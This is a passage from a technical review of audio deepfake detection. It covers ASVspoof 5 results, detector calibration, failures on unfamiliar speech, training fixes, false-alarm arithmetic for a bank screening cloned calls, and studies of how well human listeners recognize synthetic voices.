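In the full evaluation, published in 2026, Wang and colleagues ranked detectors by the minimum detection cost function (minDCF) instead of the EER. A detector's cost is 1.9 times the share of genuine recordings it rejects, plus the share of spoofs it accepts, and its minDCF is the lowest cost it achieves at any threshold. The factor of 1.9 assumes that 5% of recordings are spoofs and that accepting a spoof is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, which gives (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. A system that accepts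 every recording has a cost of 1. In the earlier example of ten genuine and ten spoofed recordings, the cost is 0.58 at the EER threshold of 55. The minDCF is 0.39, reached at a threshold of 50, where the detector rejects one genuine recording and accepts two spoofs.

### What the detectors could and could not catch

In the closed condition, 27 teams beat AASIST, the better of the two baselines, and none of the top five used a pre-trained front end. In the open condition, all of the top five used one, and detection costs were considerably lower for every type of attack. After the contest, four of those five teams ran their systems on a balanced sample of 6,000 evaluation recordings and got EERs of 3.3% to 4.3%. Pre-training is probably the main reason for the improvement, but open-condition teams could also use more labeled data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

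MaryTTS, the oldest technology in the test, was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition. It is a concatenative synthesizer, which joins short pieces of recorded human speech. The top teams were far better at catching recent zero-shot cloning systems such as XTTS. MaryTTS speech has no traces of a neural vocoder, so the signs of synthesis lie mostly at the joins and in the rhythm. All eight training attacks were neural, so closed-condition detectors had no concatenative speech to learn from. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect. Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Front ends that had learned how natural speech flows may have picked up the joins, or teams may have added older synthesizers to their training data.

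The hardest attack to detect in the open condition was a ready-made version of YourTTS, with a minDCF of 0.33. In the forensic test by Malinka and colleagues, all the YourTTS clones failed a voice match and made the examiner suspicious. The two tests used different recordings and speakers, so their results do not conflict, but they suggest that a spoof can be hard to detect without being a good imitation.

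Neural compression made detection harder than any conventional format did. On recordings processed with the neural codec EnCodec, the best closed-condition system had a minDCF of 0.35 and the runner-up 0.55. In the open condition, the three best systems stayed below 0.2, but the median for the better half of the entries was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 for other formats. The next hardest were conventional formats that keep only the narrow frequency band of a traditional phone line.

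The track for complete systems is closer to a bank's problem, because it simulates telephone calls and includes human impostors. It uses a related cost that also counts the impostors a system accepts. The best cost was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one, where the next four teams scored between 0.11 and 0.14. These costs do not reflect the most damaging compression, EnCodec, which the organizers left out of this track because it is not a telephone format. Most leading teams combined many more spoofing detectors than speaker verifiers, and one used twelve detectors with a single verifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that systems had more to gain from resisting spoofs than from recognizing speakers.

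### A good detector with a bad threshold

A minDCF, like an EER, depends on a threshold that a bank could not know in advance, so Wang and colleagues also computed the detection cost at a threshold fixed beforehand. They interpreted each score as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between genuine and spoofed speech, so the best threshold could be calculated from the assumed costs and the share of spoofs. Here it is −ln(1.9), or about −0.64, which means a recording fails only if its likelihood as spoofed speech is more than 1.9 times its likelihood as genuine speech.

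Two teams in the open condition, T45 and T27, illustrate the difference this makes. T45 had the lowest minDCF and therefore separated genuine from spoofed speech best. But its scores lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so all of them were above the fixed threshold of −0.64. T45 would have accepted every recording, and its detection cost was about 1, the same as having no detector. T27 separated the two classes slightly less well, but it had calibrated its scores with logistic regression, and its detection cost stayed low over a wide range of thresholds.

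Repairing T45 took one line of arithmetic. The logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), converts a probability to the scale that the threshold requires. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.1 becomes about −2.2. The threshold of −0.64 corresponds to a probability of 0.345. After the conversion, T45's costs fell sharply and came close to those of an ideally calibrated version. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of the recordings, so T45 was no better at telling them apart than before.

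Good calibration would also let a bank adapt a detector to its own calls without retraining it. If only one call in 1,000 is a spoof and the costs stay the same, the factor of 1.9 becomes 0.999 / (0.001 × 10), or about 100, and the threshold moves to −4.6. The bank should then reject a caller only if the recording is at least 100 times more probable as a spoof than as genuine speech. With uncalibrated scores, the bank would have to find the threshold by trial and error on labeled calls, and it may have few confirmed spoofs to test with.

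### Generators against detectors

In ASVspoof, the organizers choose the spoofs. ImageCLEF, a yearly program of contests on analyzing images and other media, ran a deepfake task in 2026 in which teams competed at both generating and detecting fakes. In March, teams received recordings of 16 speakers and generated new sentences in their voices. In April and May, teams tried to identify those fakes, along with the organizers' own, among genuine recordings. A generator's score was its audio quality multiplied by its success in evading detectors, and that success was weighted 70% for the participants' detectors and 30% for the organizers'.

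Kim and colleagues' team won both halves. Its synthetic speech evaded the participants' detectors 61% of the time and the organizers' 56%. Another of the team's entries had slightly higher audio quality but evaded the organizers' detectors only 38% of the time, so better sound did not make a fake harder to detect.

The evasion rates were high partly because many of the detectors were poor. On average, the 15 entries caught 49% of the participants' fakes, and one that caught a large share of them also rejected most genuine speech. The table lists five of the entries, with the share of held-out genuine recordings each accepted.

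| Place among detectors | Participants' fakes caught | Genuine recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 88.8% |
| 2nd | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| 3rd | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| 8th | 16.1% | 100% |
| 12th | 91.9% | 14.4% |

Only the first two caught more than 85% of the fakes while accepting more than 85% of the genuine recordings. Even the winner rejected 11% of genuine speech. A bank that received 100,000 genuine calls a day would reject more than 11,000 of them at that rate. Kim and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using their detector in practice.

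They nevertheless see a built-in advantage for defenders. Their detector scored 0.95 and their generator 0.43, and they argue that an attacker has to get past every front end, while a defender needs only one to detect a flaw. The two scores don't support this comparison. One is an average of accuracies and the other is a product of quality and evasion, so they would differ even if attack and defense were evenly matched. The detector also averaged its front ends' verdicts, so one front end could not reject a recording alone.

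Some of the winning margin came from the contest's format. Kim and colleagues marked every file with an unusual sampling rate as fake, which classified 12.5% of the test set without analyzing the voice. They then ranked all the files and labeled the 960 least suspicious as genuine, but a bank cannot rank a call against calls it has not yet received. The generators were also at a disadvantage because each team submitted its fakes before the detection round began, whereas a criminal who can call repeatedly can see which attempts work.

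### What a benchmark score means

Contests are useful for comparing designs. All teams in a closed condition work from the same data, so differences in their scores reflect their own choices, and organizers can vary one factor at a time to measure, for instance, how much a codec degrades detection. They do less to encourage variety. King warns that teams in a public contest tend to settle on proven methods, and Wang and colleagues find that the leading systems in ASVspoof 5 increasingly share the same front ends and classifiers. If so, those detectors may also share blind spots.

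Even with an accurate EER, a bank cannot predict what share of its alarms will be correct unless it also knows what share of its calls are spoofed. Suppose a detector rejects 3.3% of genuine calls and accepts 3.3% of spoofed ones, as the best systems did on the ASVspoof 5 sample. If 100 of every 100,000 calls are spoofed, the detector catches about 97 of them but also flags about 3,300 genuine calls, so about 97% of its alarms are false. A benchmark cannot supply the share of spoofed calls, which depends on the bank and on how often criminals try.

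ASVspoof 5 also covers only part of the speech that a bank receives. Its speakers read audiobooks aloud in English, whereas bank customers speak many languages, hesitate, interrupt and talk over traffic noise. Its synthesizers date from 2024 or earlier, and several were ready-made systems that anyone could download. The leading detectors made far more errors on recordings from other collections than on the contest's own.

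## Tests outside the benchmark: why detectors fail on unfamiliar speech

After ASVspoof 5, four of the five leading teams in the open condition tested their contest systems out of domain, on recordings from other collections whose generators, speakers or channels differed from those in the training data. Wang and colleagues prepared 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings for each set. Four of the outside sets came from earlier ASVspoof contests. The fifth, In-the-Wild, contains speech by celebrities and politicians from social networks and video sites. The table gives each system's equal error rate (EER).

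| System | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2015 | ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech | ASVspoof 2021, telephone task | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| T27 | 3.30% | 10.4% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

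Every error rate outside ASVspoof 5 was above 10%, except for T43's 6.85% on In-the-Wild. T43 also had the two highest error rates in the table, so a good result on one unfamiliar collection doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The systems made about three times as many errors on the 2015 spoofs as on ASVspoof 5, even though the 2015 spoofs were nine years old at the time of the contest, so better fakes don't explain the failures.

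Wang and colleagues then measured how much the choice of training data matters. They trained a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, and tested the seven versions on 14 collections. The next table shows the EERs for four of these collections and the average for all 14. DFADD contains fakes from recent kinds of generator, the part of ADD 2022 used here contains noisy Mandarin speech, and Codecfake contains fakes from neural codecs.

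| Training sets | In-the-Wild | DFADD | ADD 2022 | Codecfake | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.3% | 21.0% | 31.5% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| 2019 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 33.9% | 34.1% | 17.0% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 24.1% | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| 2015 and 2019 | 10.9% | 14.3% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 27.0% | 24.6% | 11.5% |
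| All three | 3.1% | 5.4% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 11.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from ASVspoof 5, probably because of its many speakers and newer generators. Adding both older sets to ASVspoof 5 left the average error rate unchanged and raised the error rates on DFADD and Codecfake. No combination brought the error rate on Codecfake below 20%.

This detector also did better on In-the-Wild than any of the four contest systems, although its EER on ASVspoof 5 was 10.6%, far above theirs. The two experiments used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the teams had tuned their systems to the contest's recordings.

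### Fakes collected from the internet

The In-the-Wild dataset was the first large demonstration of this problem. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, collected 219 video and audio files whose makers openly presented them as fakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. They cut these into short clips and added genuine speech by the same 58 people, matched as far as possible for style, emotion and background noise. The collection has 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of genuine speech.

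They then rebuilt twelve detectors from published designs, trained them on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on both collections. RawNet2's EER rose from 3.2% to 37.8%. RawGAT-ST, the best of the twelve on ASVspoof, went from 1.2% to 37.2%, and one light convolutional network went from 6.4% to 65.6%. An EER above 50% means that fakes tend to get higher scores than genuine speech, so the network had learned a cue that worked in reverse on the new recordings. Training RawNet2 on the whole of ASVspoof 2019, including the test part, barely lowered its best EER on In-the-Wild, from 33.9% to 33.1%.

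*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected media that users of social networks and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. The aim was to find fakes that worried people, whereas the makers of the In-the-Wild fakes were not trying to fool anyone. The audio part has 56.5 hours in 42 languages. Three open-source detectors, including AASIST and RawNet2, had an AUC 48% lower on it than on the benchmarks in their original publications. Those earlier scores were close to 1, so the new ones were close to random guessing.

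Commercial detectors did better, but according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues consider 90% achievable, because their trained labelers disagreed on only 7.9% of the audio clips that two people checked. People tend to submit clips they can't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than everyday audio. But the labeling favors commercial detectors. When the labelers couldn't trace a clip to its source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, which leaves out some of the fakes that these detectors miss.

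### Newer generators, live calls and background sound

Both collections are now old by the standards of speech synthesis. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 12,000 clips of everyday dialogue generated with three more recent systems. Dia2 keeps a record of the conversation so far, which prevents the voice from drifting between sentences. Maya1 uses a language model to predict audio codes and can add laughter or whispering. MeloTTS is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Detectors that caught one system's speech could miss another's, and those that rely on a speech recognition model did poorly on Maya1. Only a detector from UncovAI, the company where the researchers work, was nearly perfect on all three, so an independent test would be more convincing.

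Live calls add another difficulty, because calling apps suppress noise, cancel echoes, compress the sound and fill in lost data before anyone hears it. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played genuine and synthetic speech in English and Chinese through seven apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded the sound on a second computer. The synthetic speech came from seven text-to-speech and three voice conversion systems. The dataset contains about 600 hours of speech, with two versions of each utterance, one from before transmission and one from after.

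Eight detectors of the same type, a pre-trained front end with AASIST as its classifier, were each trained on a different public collection. Their EERs on RTCFake ranged from 34% to 50%. The EERs were already between 30% and 51% on the recordings that had not gone through an app, so transmission wasn't the main reason for the errors. The detector trained on ASVspoof 5, for instance, had an EER of 42.5% before transmission and 44.9% after it.

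The effect of the apps is clearer in a detector trained on speech from the same generators. When Xue and colleagues trained one on their own recordings from before transmission, its EER was 5.4% on similar recordings and 13.8% on transmitted ones. The EER varied widely by app, from 6.8% to 20.4%.

Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, tested speech mixed with other sounds, where the speech, the background or both could be synthetic. When only the speech was fake, their four detectors had average EERs of 21% to 24%, but the rates varied widely by source. They were 3% to 10% on fakes from two collections that also appeared in the training data, and 37% to 50% on fakes from SoulX-Podcast, a conversational generator absent from that data. The unfamiliar generator therefore mattered far more than the background. When the background was synthetic too, the EERs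 on SoulX-Podcast fell to between 16% and 20%, because the detectors could pick up the fake background instead.

### Harder or only different

A detector may fail on new speech because the fakes are better, or because they differ from the ones it learned from. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, devised a way to separate these two explanations. Suppose D is the collection a detector trained on and D′ is a new one, and write E(D→D′) for the EER after training on D and testing on D′. The rise in errors then splits into two parts:

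E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The first bracket, the "hardness" gap, is large if the new collection is difficult even for a detector trained on it. The second, the "difference" gap, is large if a detector trained on the new collection does well on it but one trained on the old collection fails.

Müller and colleagues tried this method with four detectors. To check that it could pick up hardness, they cut the ASVspoof 2019 clips to a quarter of a second. RawNet2's EER rose by 33.4 points, of which 30.4 were due to hardness, as expected when most of the audio is missing.

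The result was reversed on In-the-Wild, where the four detectors' EERs rose by 30 to 78 points and hardness accounted for at most 0.1 points of each rise. For the detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end, hardness contributed 0.1 points of the 30.3-point rise and difference contributed 30.2. For RawNet2, hardness was negative, meaning that In-the-Wild was easier than ASVspoof 2019 for a detector trained on In-the-Wild.

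These figures may understate how hard detection is. The detectors were trained on 80% of each collection and tested on the remaining 20%. If clips from the same video ended up in both parts, a detector could succeed by recognizing the video. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The new fakes were still far from genuine speech in total variation distance, but the detectors relied on the wrong features to tell them apart.

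Müller and colleagues argue that larger networks can help with the hardness gap but may do little for the difference gap. A bank could close the difference gap by retraining its detector on the new fakes, but it would first need labeled examples of them.

### Shortcuts, generators, channels and languages

Detectors learn some cues that have little to do with synthesis. The best-documented is the length of the silences around the speech, which detectors in the 2021 contest also relied on. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, tested this shortcut on ASVspoof 2019. A model given only the length of the opening silence was right up to 85% of the time, with an EER of 15.1%. Removing the silences raised RawNet2's EER from 3.6% to 15.5%.

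The difference in silence between real and fake speech comes only partly from how the organizers prepared the files. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) describes later work which found that text-to-speech systems produce proportionally less silence than people do. Some of their fakes remained harder to detect without the silence, even for retrained detectors. But silence can't be the only shortcut, because the detectors in the "hardness" experiment failed on new collections even though the researchers had trimmed the silences from all the data. They suspect other shortcuts exist that people would find harder to notice.

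Detectors also learn the traces of particular generators. Cuccovillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a detector learned to recognize speech from several neural vocoders, but rarely recognized speech from a vocoder absent from its training data. A bank's detector could go out of date whenever criminals change software, even if the new software is no better than the old.

Phone lines and calling apps can remove the traces that a detector has learned to look for. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that the traces of neural vocoders are concentrated between 4,000 and 8,000 hertz. A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it can't carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Xue and colleagues note that noise suppression in calling apps can also smooth away fine traces while making the speech clearer.

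The damage a channel does also depends on the detector's front end. Ge and colleagues muted one band of frequencies at a time. For a detector built on XLS-R, a front end pre-trained on speech in many languages, muting the lowest band did the most harm, raising its EER on fake speech from 21.2% to 32.5%. For a detector built on the speech recognition model Whisper, muting the highest band did the most harm, raising its EER from 23.2% to 28.4%. An old phone line would therefore remove the Whisper detector's most useful band but keep most of the XLS-R detector's.

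The effect of language is harder to isolate, because collections in different languages usually use different generators too. Cui and colleagues trained a detector on English and Chinese and got EERs of about 1% on those languages, but 3.9% to 5.7% on Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean. In their comparison of systems, most of the others had EERs above 20% on the Mandarin contest ADD 2022, including many that did well on English collections. Noise and unfamiliar generators probably explain some of that. A bank that uses a single threshold for all its customers could still reject more genuine calls from speakers of languages that are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues mention adding synthetic English speech in various accents to the training data as a partial remedy.

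### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is more varied training data, and the results with ASVspoof 5 show that it can help a great deal. But variety also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues point out that when all the genuine recordings come from similar conditions, a detector is more likely to learn the signs of synthesis than differences between microphones or rooms. They also cite work in which detectors trained on a carefully reduced set did at least as well as those trained on all the data.

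Distorting the training recordings can also backfire. When Cui and colleagues added noise and changed the speed and volume, their detector's EER rose from 1.2% to 2.3% on clean speech and from 3.6% to 4.7% on speech with the same kinds of distortion. They lowered the EERs to 0.9% and 2.4% by instead altering only the high frequencies, in whatever way most confused the detector at each step of training. The aim was to stop the detector from depending on fragile high-frequency traces.

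Another approach is to train on fakes that are as close as possible to genuine speech. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) passed the ASVspoof 2019 training recordings through software that compresses and rebuilds speech. The rebuilt recordings sound the same as the originals but contain slight traces of the software, and the detector learned to mark them all as fake. Two of the four programs they tried raised the average EER over five test collections from 15.8% to more than 20%. The best program, a diffusion model that builds sound by gradually removing noise, lowered the average to 12.2%. Changes to the network and its training objective lowered it further, to 8.2%.

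Codecfake remained difficult, although the equal error rate on it fell from 36.8% to 20.2%. The method also makes a bank more likely to reject genuine callers whose speech has passed through a neural codec.

Other researchers look for domain-invariant features, which stay the same when the channel or generator changes. Xue and colleagues noticed that calling apps heavily distort short slices of sound but keep phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, fairly intact. They averaged the detector's internal representation over each phoneme and trained it with a penalty for differences between the averages before and after transmission. Its EER on transmitted speech was 6.8%, compared with 8.6% for a detector trained on the same recordings without the penalty. On one app, the EER of the detector trained with the penalty was still 10.2%.

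The earlier layers of pre-trained front ends may already contain general features. In *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on six other collections. The average EER was 16.9% with all 24 layers of the front end and 8.4% with only the first seven. But only the results on those six collections showed that seven was the best number. On ASVspoof 2019 itself, six and eight layers gave the lowest EER, 0.4%, but they averaged 10.4% and 11.6% on the other collections.

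Cuccovillo and colleagues favor rhythm and intonation as cues, which a codec is less likely to disturb than fine acoustic traces. Some detectors already use these cues, and others look for poorly expressed emotion. But these features vary between languages. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, for example, whereas in many other languages it mainly adds expression.

### Low error rates on old test sets

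Several detectors published in 2026 have error rates near 1%, unlike the systems described above. Cui and colleagues' best detector has an average EER of 1.51% on five collections it wasn't trained on. But those collections date from 2019 to 2022, while the training data contains fakes from 40 newer tools and commercial services. The ASVspoof 5 systems also did badly on old fakes, so this result is an improvement, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work on next year's generators.

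Most of the improvement seems to come from the training data. A plain version of Whisper that Cui and colleagues trained on the same recordings, without their new methods, averaged 2.73%, compared with 3.36% for the best of the 25 outside systems in their comparison.

A low error rate on one familiar collection is even weaker evidence that a detector will work on unfamiliar speech. MoLEx, one of the 25 outside systems, has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.03% on In-the-Wild and 31.94% on ADD 2022. The developers of these systems used different training data, and some have not disclosed theirs, so outsiders can't rule out that a system was trained on the test recordings. Researchers still use In-the-Wild to represent real-world conditions. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) calls it a "realistic proxy for deployment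 conditions", although its fakes are at least four years old.

Detectors did worse in tests on new material. *Beyond Speech* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a contest on detecting fake speech, singing, music and environmental sounds. One of the entry's main detectors had F1 scores of 97% to 98% on singing, music and environmental sounds, but only 84% on speech. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Training with extra distortions designed for speech lowered the speech score to 81%.

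Cui and colleagues again report the best result on unfamiliar generators, an equal error rate of 0.53% on fakes from commercial services that were not in their detector's training data. But these fakes come from the same project as the training data, so the two sets of recordings may be more alike than their generators are. In the tests with SoulX-Podcast and RTCFake, where both the fakes and the source of the data were new to the detectors, most error rates were above 33%.

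### One million calls

When clones are rare, most alarms are false even at benchmark error rates, and unfamiliar speech makes this much worse. Suppose a bank receives one million calls, 1,000 of them from voice clones. At the equal error rate of 3.30% that T27 achieved on ASVspoof 5, about one flag in 35 is a clone. At T27's 13.37% on In-the-Wild, a detector catches 866 clones but also flags 133,566 genuine callers, so about one flag in 155 is a clone. If staff spend two minutes on each flag, the total review time rises from about 1,130 hours to about 4,480.

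Before the bank's detector scores a call, the odds that the call comes from a clone are 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is about 29 at an EER of 3.30% and 6.5 at 13.37%, but it would have to be 999 for half the flags to be correct.

The bank can raise the ratio by flagging only the most suspicious calls, but it will then miss more clones. How many more it misses depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of genuine and cloned calls follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the bank can set its threshold precisely.

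| Detector's EER | Share of genuine callers flagged | Genuine callers flagged | Clones caught, of 1,000 | Flags per clone caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30% | 3.30% | 32,967 | 967 | 35 |
| 3.30% | 1% | 9,990 | 912 | 12 |
| 3.30% | 0.1% | 999 | 721 | 2.4 |
| 13.37% | 13.37% | 133,566 | 866 | 155 |
| 13.37% | 1% | 9,990 | 457 | 23 |
| 13.37% | 0.1% | 999 | 192 | 6.2 |

With the better detector, a strict threshold is reasonable because the bank bothers 999 genuine callers instead of nearly 33,000 and still catches 72% of the clones. With the weaker one, the same policy lets four out of five clones through. Real scores may also not follow bell curves so neatly. For instance, if a few thousand genuine customers use a codec that makes their speech look synthetic, their calls may be among the most suspicious at any threshold.

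The bank can measure the false-alarm rate on its own lines from a random sample of calls, because 999 in every 1,000 are genuine. To measure the catch rate, it needs confirmed clones made with the software criminals are using now, and the clones it knows about will mostly be ones it has already caught.

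## Listening experiments: how well people recognize a synthetic voice

A bank that doesn't trust its detection software could ask its employees to listen for synthetic voices instead. Researchers usually test this skill by playing short recordings to volunteers and asking which ones are real. Like the software, a listener can miss a synthetic voice or mistake a real one for a fake.

*ASVspoof 2019* describes an early test in which 1,145 listeners imagined working in a bank's call center and scored recordings from 1 to 10 for how human they sounded and how closely they matched an earlier recording of the customer. One of the 13 synthesis systems matched the real customers so well that listeners scored its speech no differently from theirs. Listeners easily recognized speech from some systems as artificial, even though it fooled the organizers' baseline detectors. The instructions also told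 listeners to treat any artificial voice as a different speaker, so an authorized agent using a clone of the customer's voice would fail this test too.

### The skepticism shift

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) tested listeners with an online game. Players hear a clip as often as they like, mark it as real or fake, and then see the correct answer alongside a detector's answer. Half of the clips are genuine. The game picks fakes more often from systems that have fooled earlier players. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the game with newer fakes.

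| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes recognized as fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips recognized as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong call this change a "skepticism shift". In their view, people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before but have become more suspicious of real recordings.

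The figures only partly support that reading. Listeners became a little readier to answer "fake", but they also became worse at telling fake clips from genuine ones. The share of fakes they caught minus the share of genuine clips they wrongly flagged fell from 45.6 percentage points to 35.3. Greater suspicion alone would have led them to call more clips of both kinds fake, and so to catch more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer.

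The genuine clips also changed between the two studies. They came from ASVspoof 2019 in 2021, and in 2026 from the more varied recordings of ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild and from LJSpeech, a collection of one woman reading aloud. Some of the clips used in 2026 may sound less natural.

Better fakes can also make people doubt real speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 human voices to two groups of 50 British listeners on the same day. The group that heard them mixed with stock voices invented by the commercial service ElevenLabs judged 81% of the human voices to be human. The group that heard them mixed with ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers judged only 62% to be human. Something similar may have happened in the game, where players who had just learned that a convincing clip was fake had a reason to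 doubt the next one. The fall in accuracy on real speech may therefore reflect the fakes in the test more than people's trust in recordings generally.

A bank could not act on judgments like these. If its employees did as well as the 2026 players on the earlier example of one million calls, 1,000 of them from clones, they would catch 712 clones but also flag about 359,000 genuine callers. Only about one flag in 505 would be correct. Employees who rarely hear a clone may be less suspicious than the players and so flag fewer genuine callers, but they would then probably miss more clones.

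### Generators, practice and a detector for comparison

The difficulty depended heavily on the kind of generator. Players recognized 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5 and 75% to 77% of those from two other families of open systems, but only 65.9% of those from systems that work like a language model and 61.3% of those from commercial services. Müller and Choong point out that these last two groups are also among the easiest to obtain, so the overall figure of 71.2% probably overstates how well a bank employee would do against a criminal with a current tool.

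Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0% in players' first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and leveled off after about 20. Some of this gain may come from selection, because only 136 people were still playing at round 50 and better players may have stayed longer. Players also learned of each mistake immediately, whereas a bank employee may never learn which callers were clones. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* describes a brief training session that changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't improve their judgments.

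Players who rated themselves as experts in information technology scored about four points higher than the rest. Age and native language made little difference, although in 2021 older players and non-native speakers had done worse. Anyone could play, so the sample was self-selected, and most players were young. They used their own headphones or loudspeakers, and every clip was in English. Müller and Choong included anyone who had played at least five rounds, while the 2021 study required ten, and the extra beginners may have lowered the 2026 scores slightly.

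A detector that judged the same clips was right 94.5% of the time. It combines a wav2vec 2.0 front end with AASIST and was trained on a mix of public and internal data. The fakes in the game came largely from public collections, so the training data may have included speech from the same generators, or even the same recordings. The 94.5% figure therefore doesn't show how well the detector would do on unfamiliar speech, where detectors often fail. Even with this possible advantage, it recognized only 83.7% of the fakes from systems that work like a language model.

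Müller and Choong describe the detector's accuracy as stable since 2021, when it was 95.5%. But in 2021 Müller and colleagues found that a detector could reach 95% on those recordings by using the silences around the speech. A second detector, trained without that shortcut, did about as well as the human players and struggled with the same fakes. Machines may have improved more than the two figures suggest, or the newer test may have been easier for them.

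### Clones of particular people

A bank employee who checks a caller by ear has to judge both whether the voice is the customer's and whether it is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these judgments separately. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs. To test the first judgment, they asked 304 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, without telling them that some voices might be synthetic. The typical listener answered "same" for all pairs of real recordings of one person, 83% of pairs of a real voice and its clone, and 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices.

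*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) made the comparison harder by taking recordings of 100 public figures from different interviews and podcasts. Its 1,290 listeners usually did not recognize the speaker, as is normal in a call center.

| Second recording | Share of judgments that it was the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same person in a different recording | 69% |
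| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A different person of similar age, accent group and the same gender | 26% |

The task is closer to comparing today's call with one from last year. An employee who rejected every caller who sounded like someone else would turn away 41% of clones, but also 31% of genuine customers. People's voices vary from one occasion to the next, and listeners who don't know the speaker tend to mistake that variation for a different speaker. In the earlier comparison of software scores, clones could match a sample more closely than the person's own later recordings did. Tang and Groh's listeners, by contrast, heard clones as a different person slightly more often than genuine recordings, but a ten-point difference is too small to base a decision on.

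Knowing the speaker may help people recognize a synthetic voice. In a survey that played real and synthetic voices, *Hello, It's Me* (2021) found that listeners did better with familiar speakers, and also when they knew that some of the speech might be fake. But in another study, people recognized a cloned voice only 37% of the time, even though it copied a professor they knew. That study is one of 12 that Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* Five of the 12 found accuracies between 60% and 80%, and six, including the one with the professor, found lower ones.

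Gohsen and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 30 listeners first heard the real voices of four newsreaders and then judged clones of those voices. The next table compares this test with the other tests of whether a voice is real. The last column shows the same difference as before, and a listener who guessed would score 0.

| Test | Synthetic speech | Fakes caught | Genuine speech flagged | Difference in points |
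|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2021) | 13 older systems | 72.9% | 27.3% | 45.6 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | Stock voices | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35.3 |
| Gohsen and colleagues | Newsreader clones | 63% | 30% | 33 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones of 220 speakers | 60.8% | 32.6% | 28.2 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | Clones of 40 speakers | 42% | 38% | 4 |

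Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could tell stock voices from human ones but could barely tell clones from human voices. When a third group heard all three kinds together, they judged 72% of human voices, 70% of clones and 39% of stock voices to be human. If that pattern held on the phone, bank employees would recognize Ana's authorized agent as synthetic, if it used a stock voice, more easily than a criminal's clone of her voice, which is the opposite of what a bank needs. However, the recordings were unusually clean. To compare the voices at their best, Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and the synthetic speech, which may have removed signs of a real person.

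### Cues, warnings and divided attention

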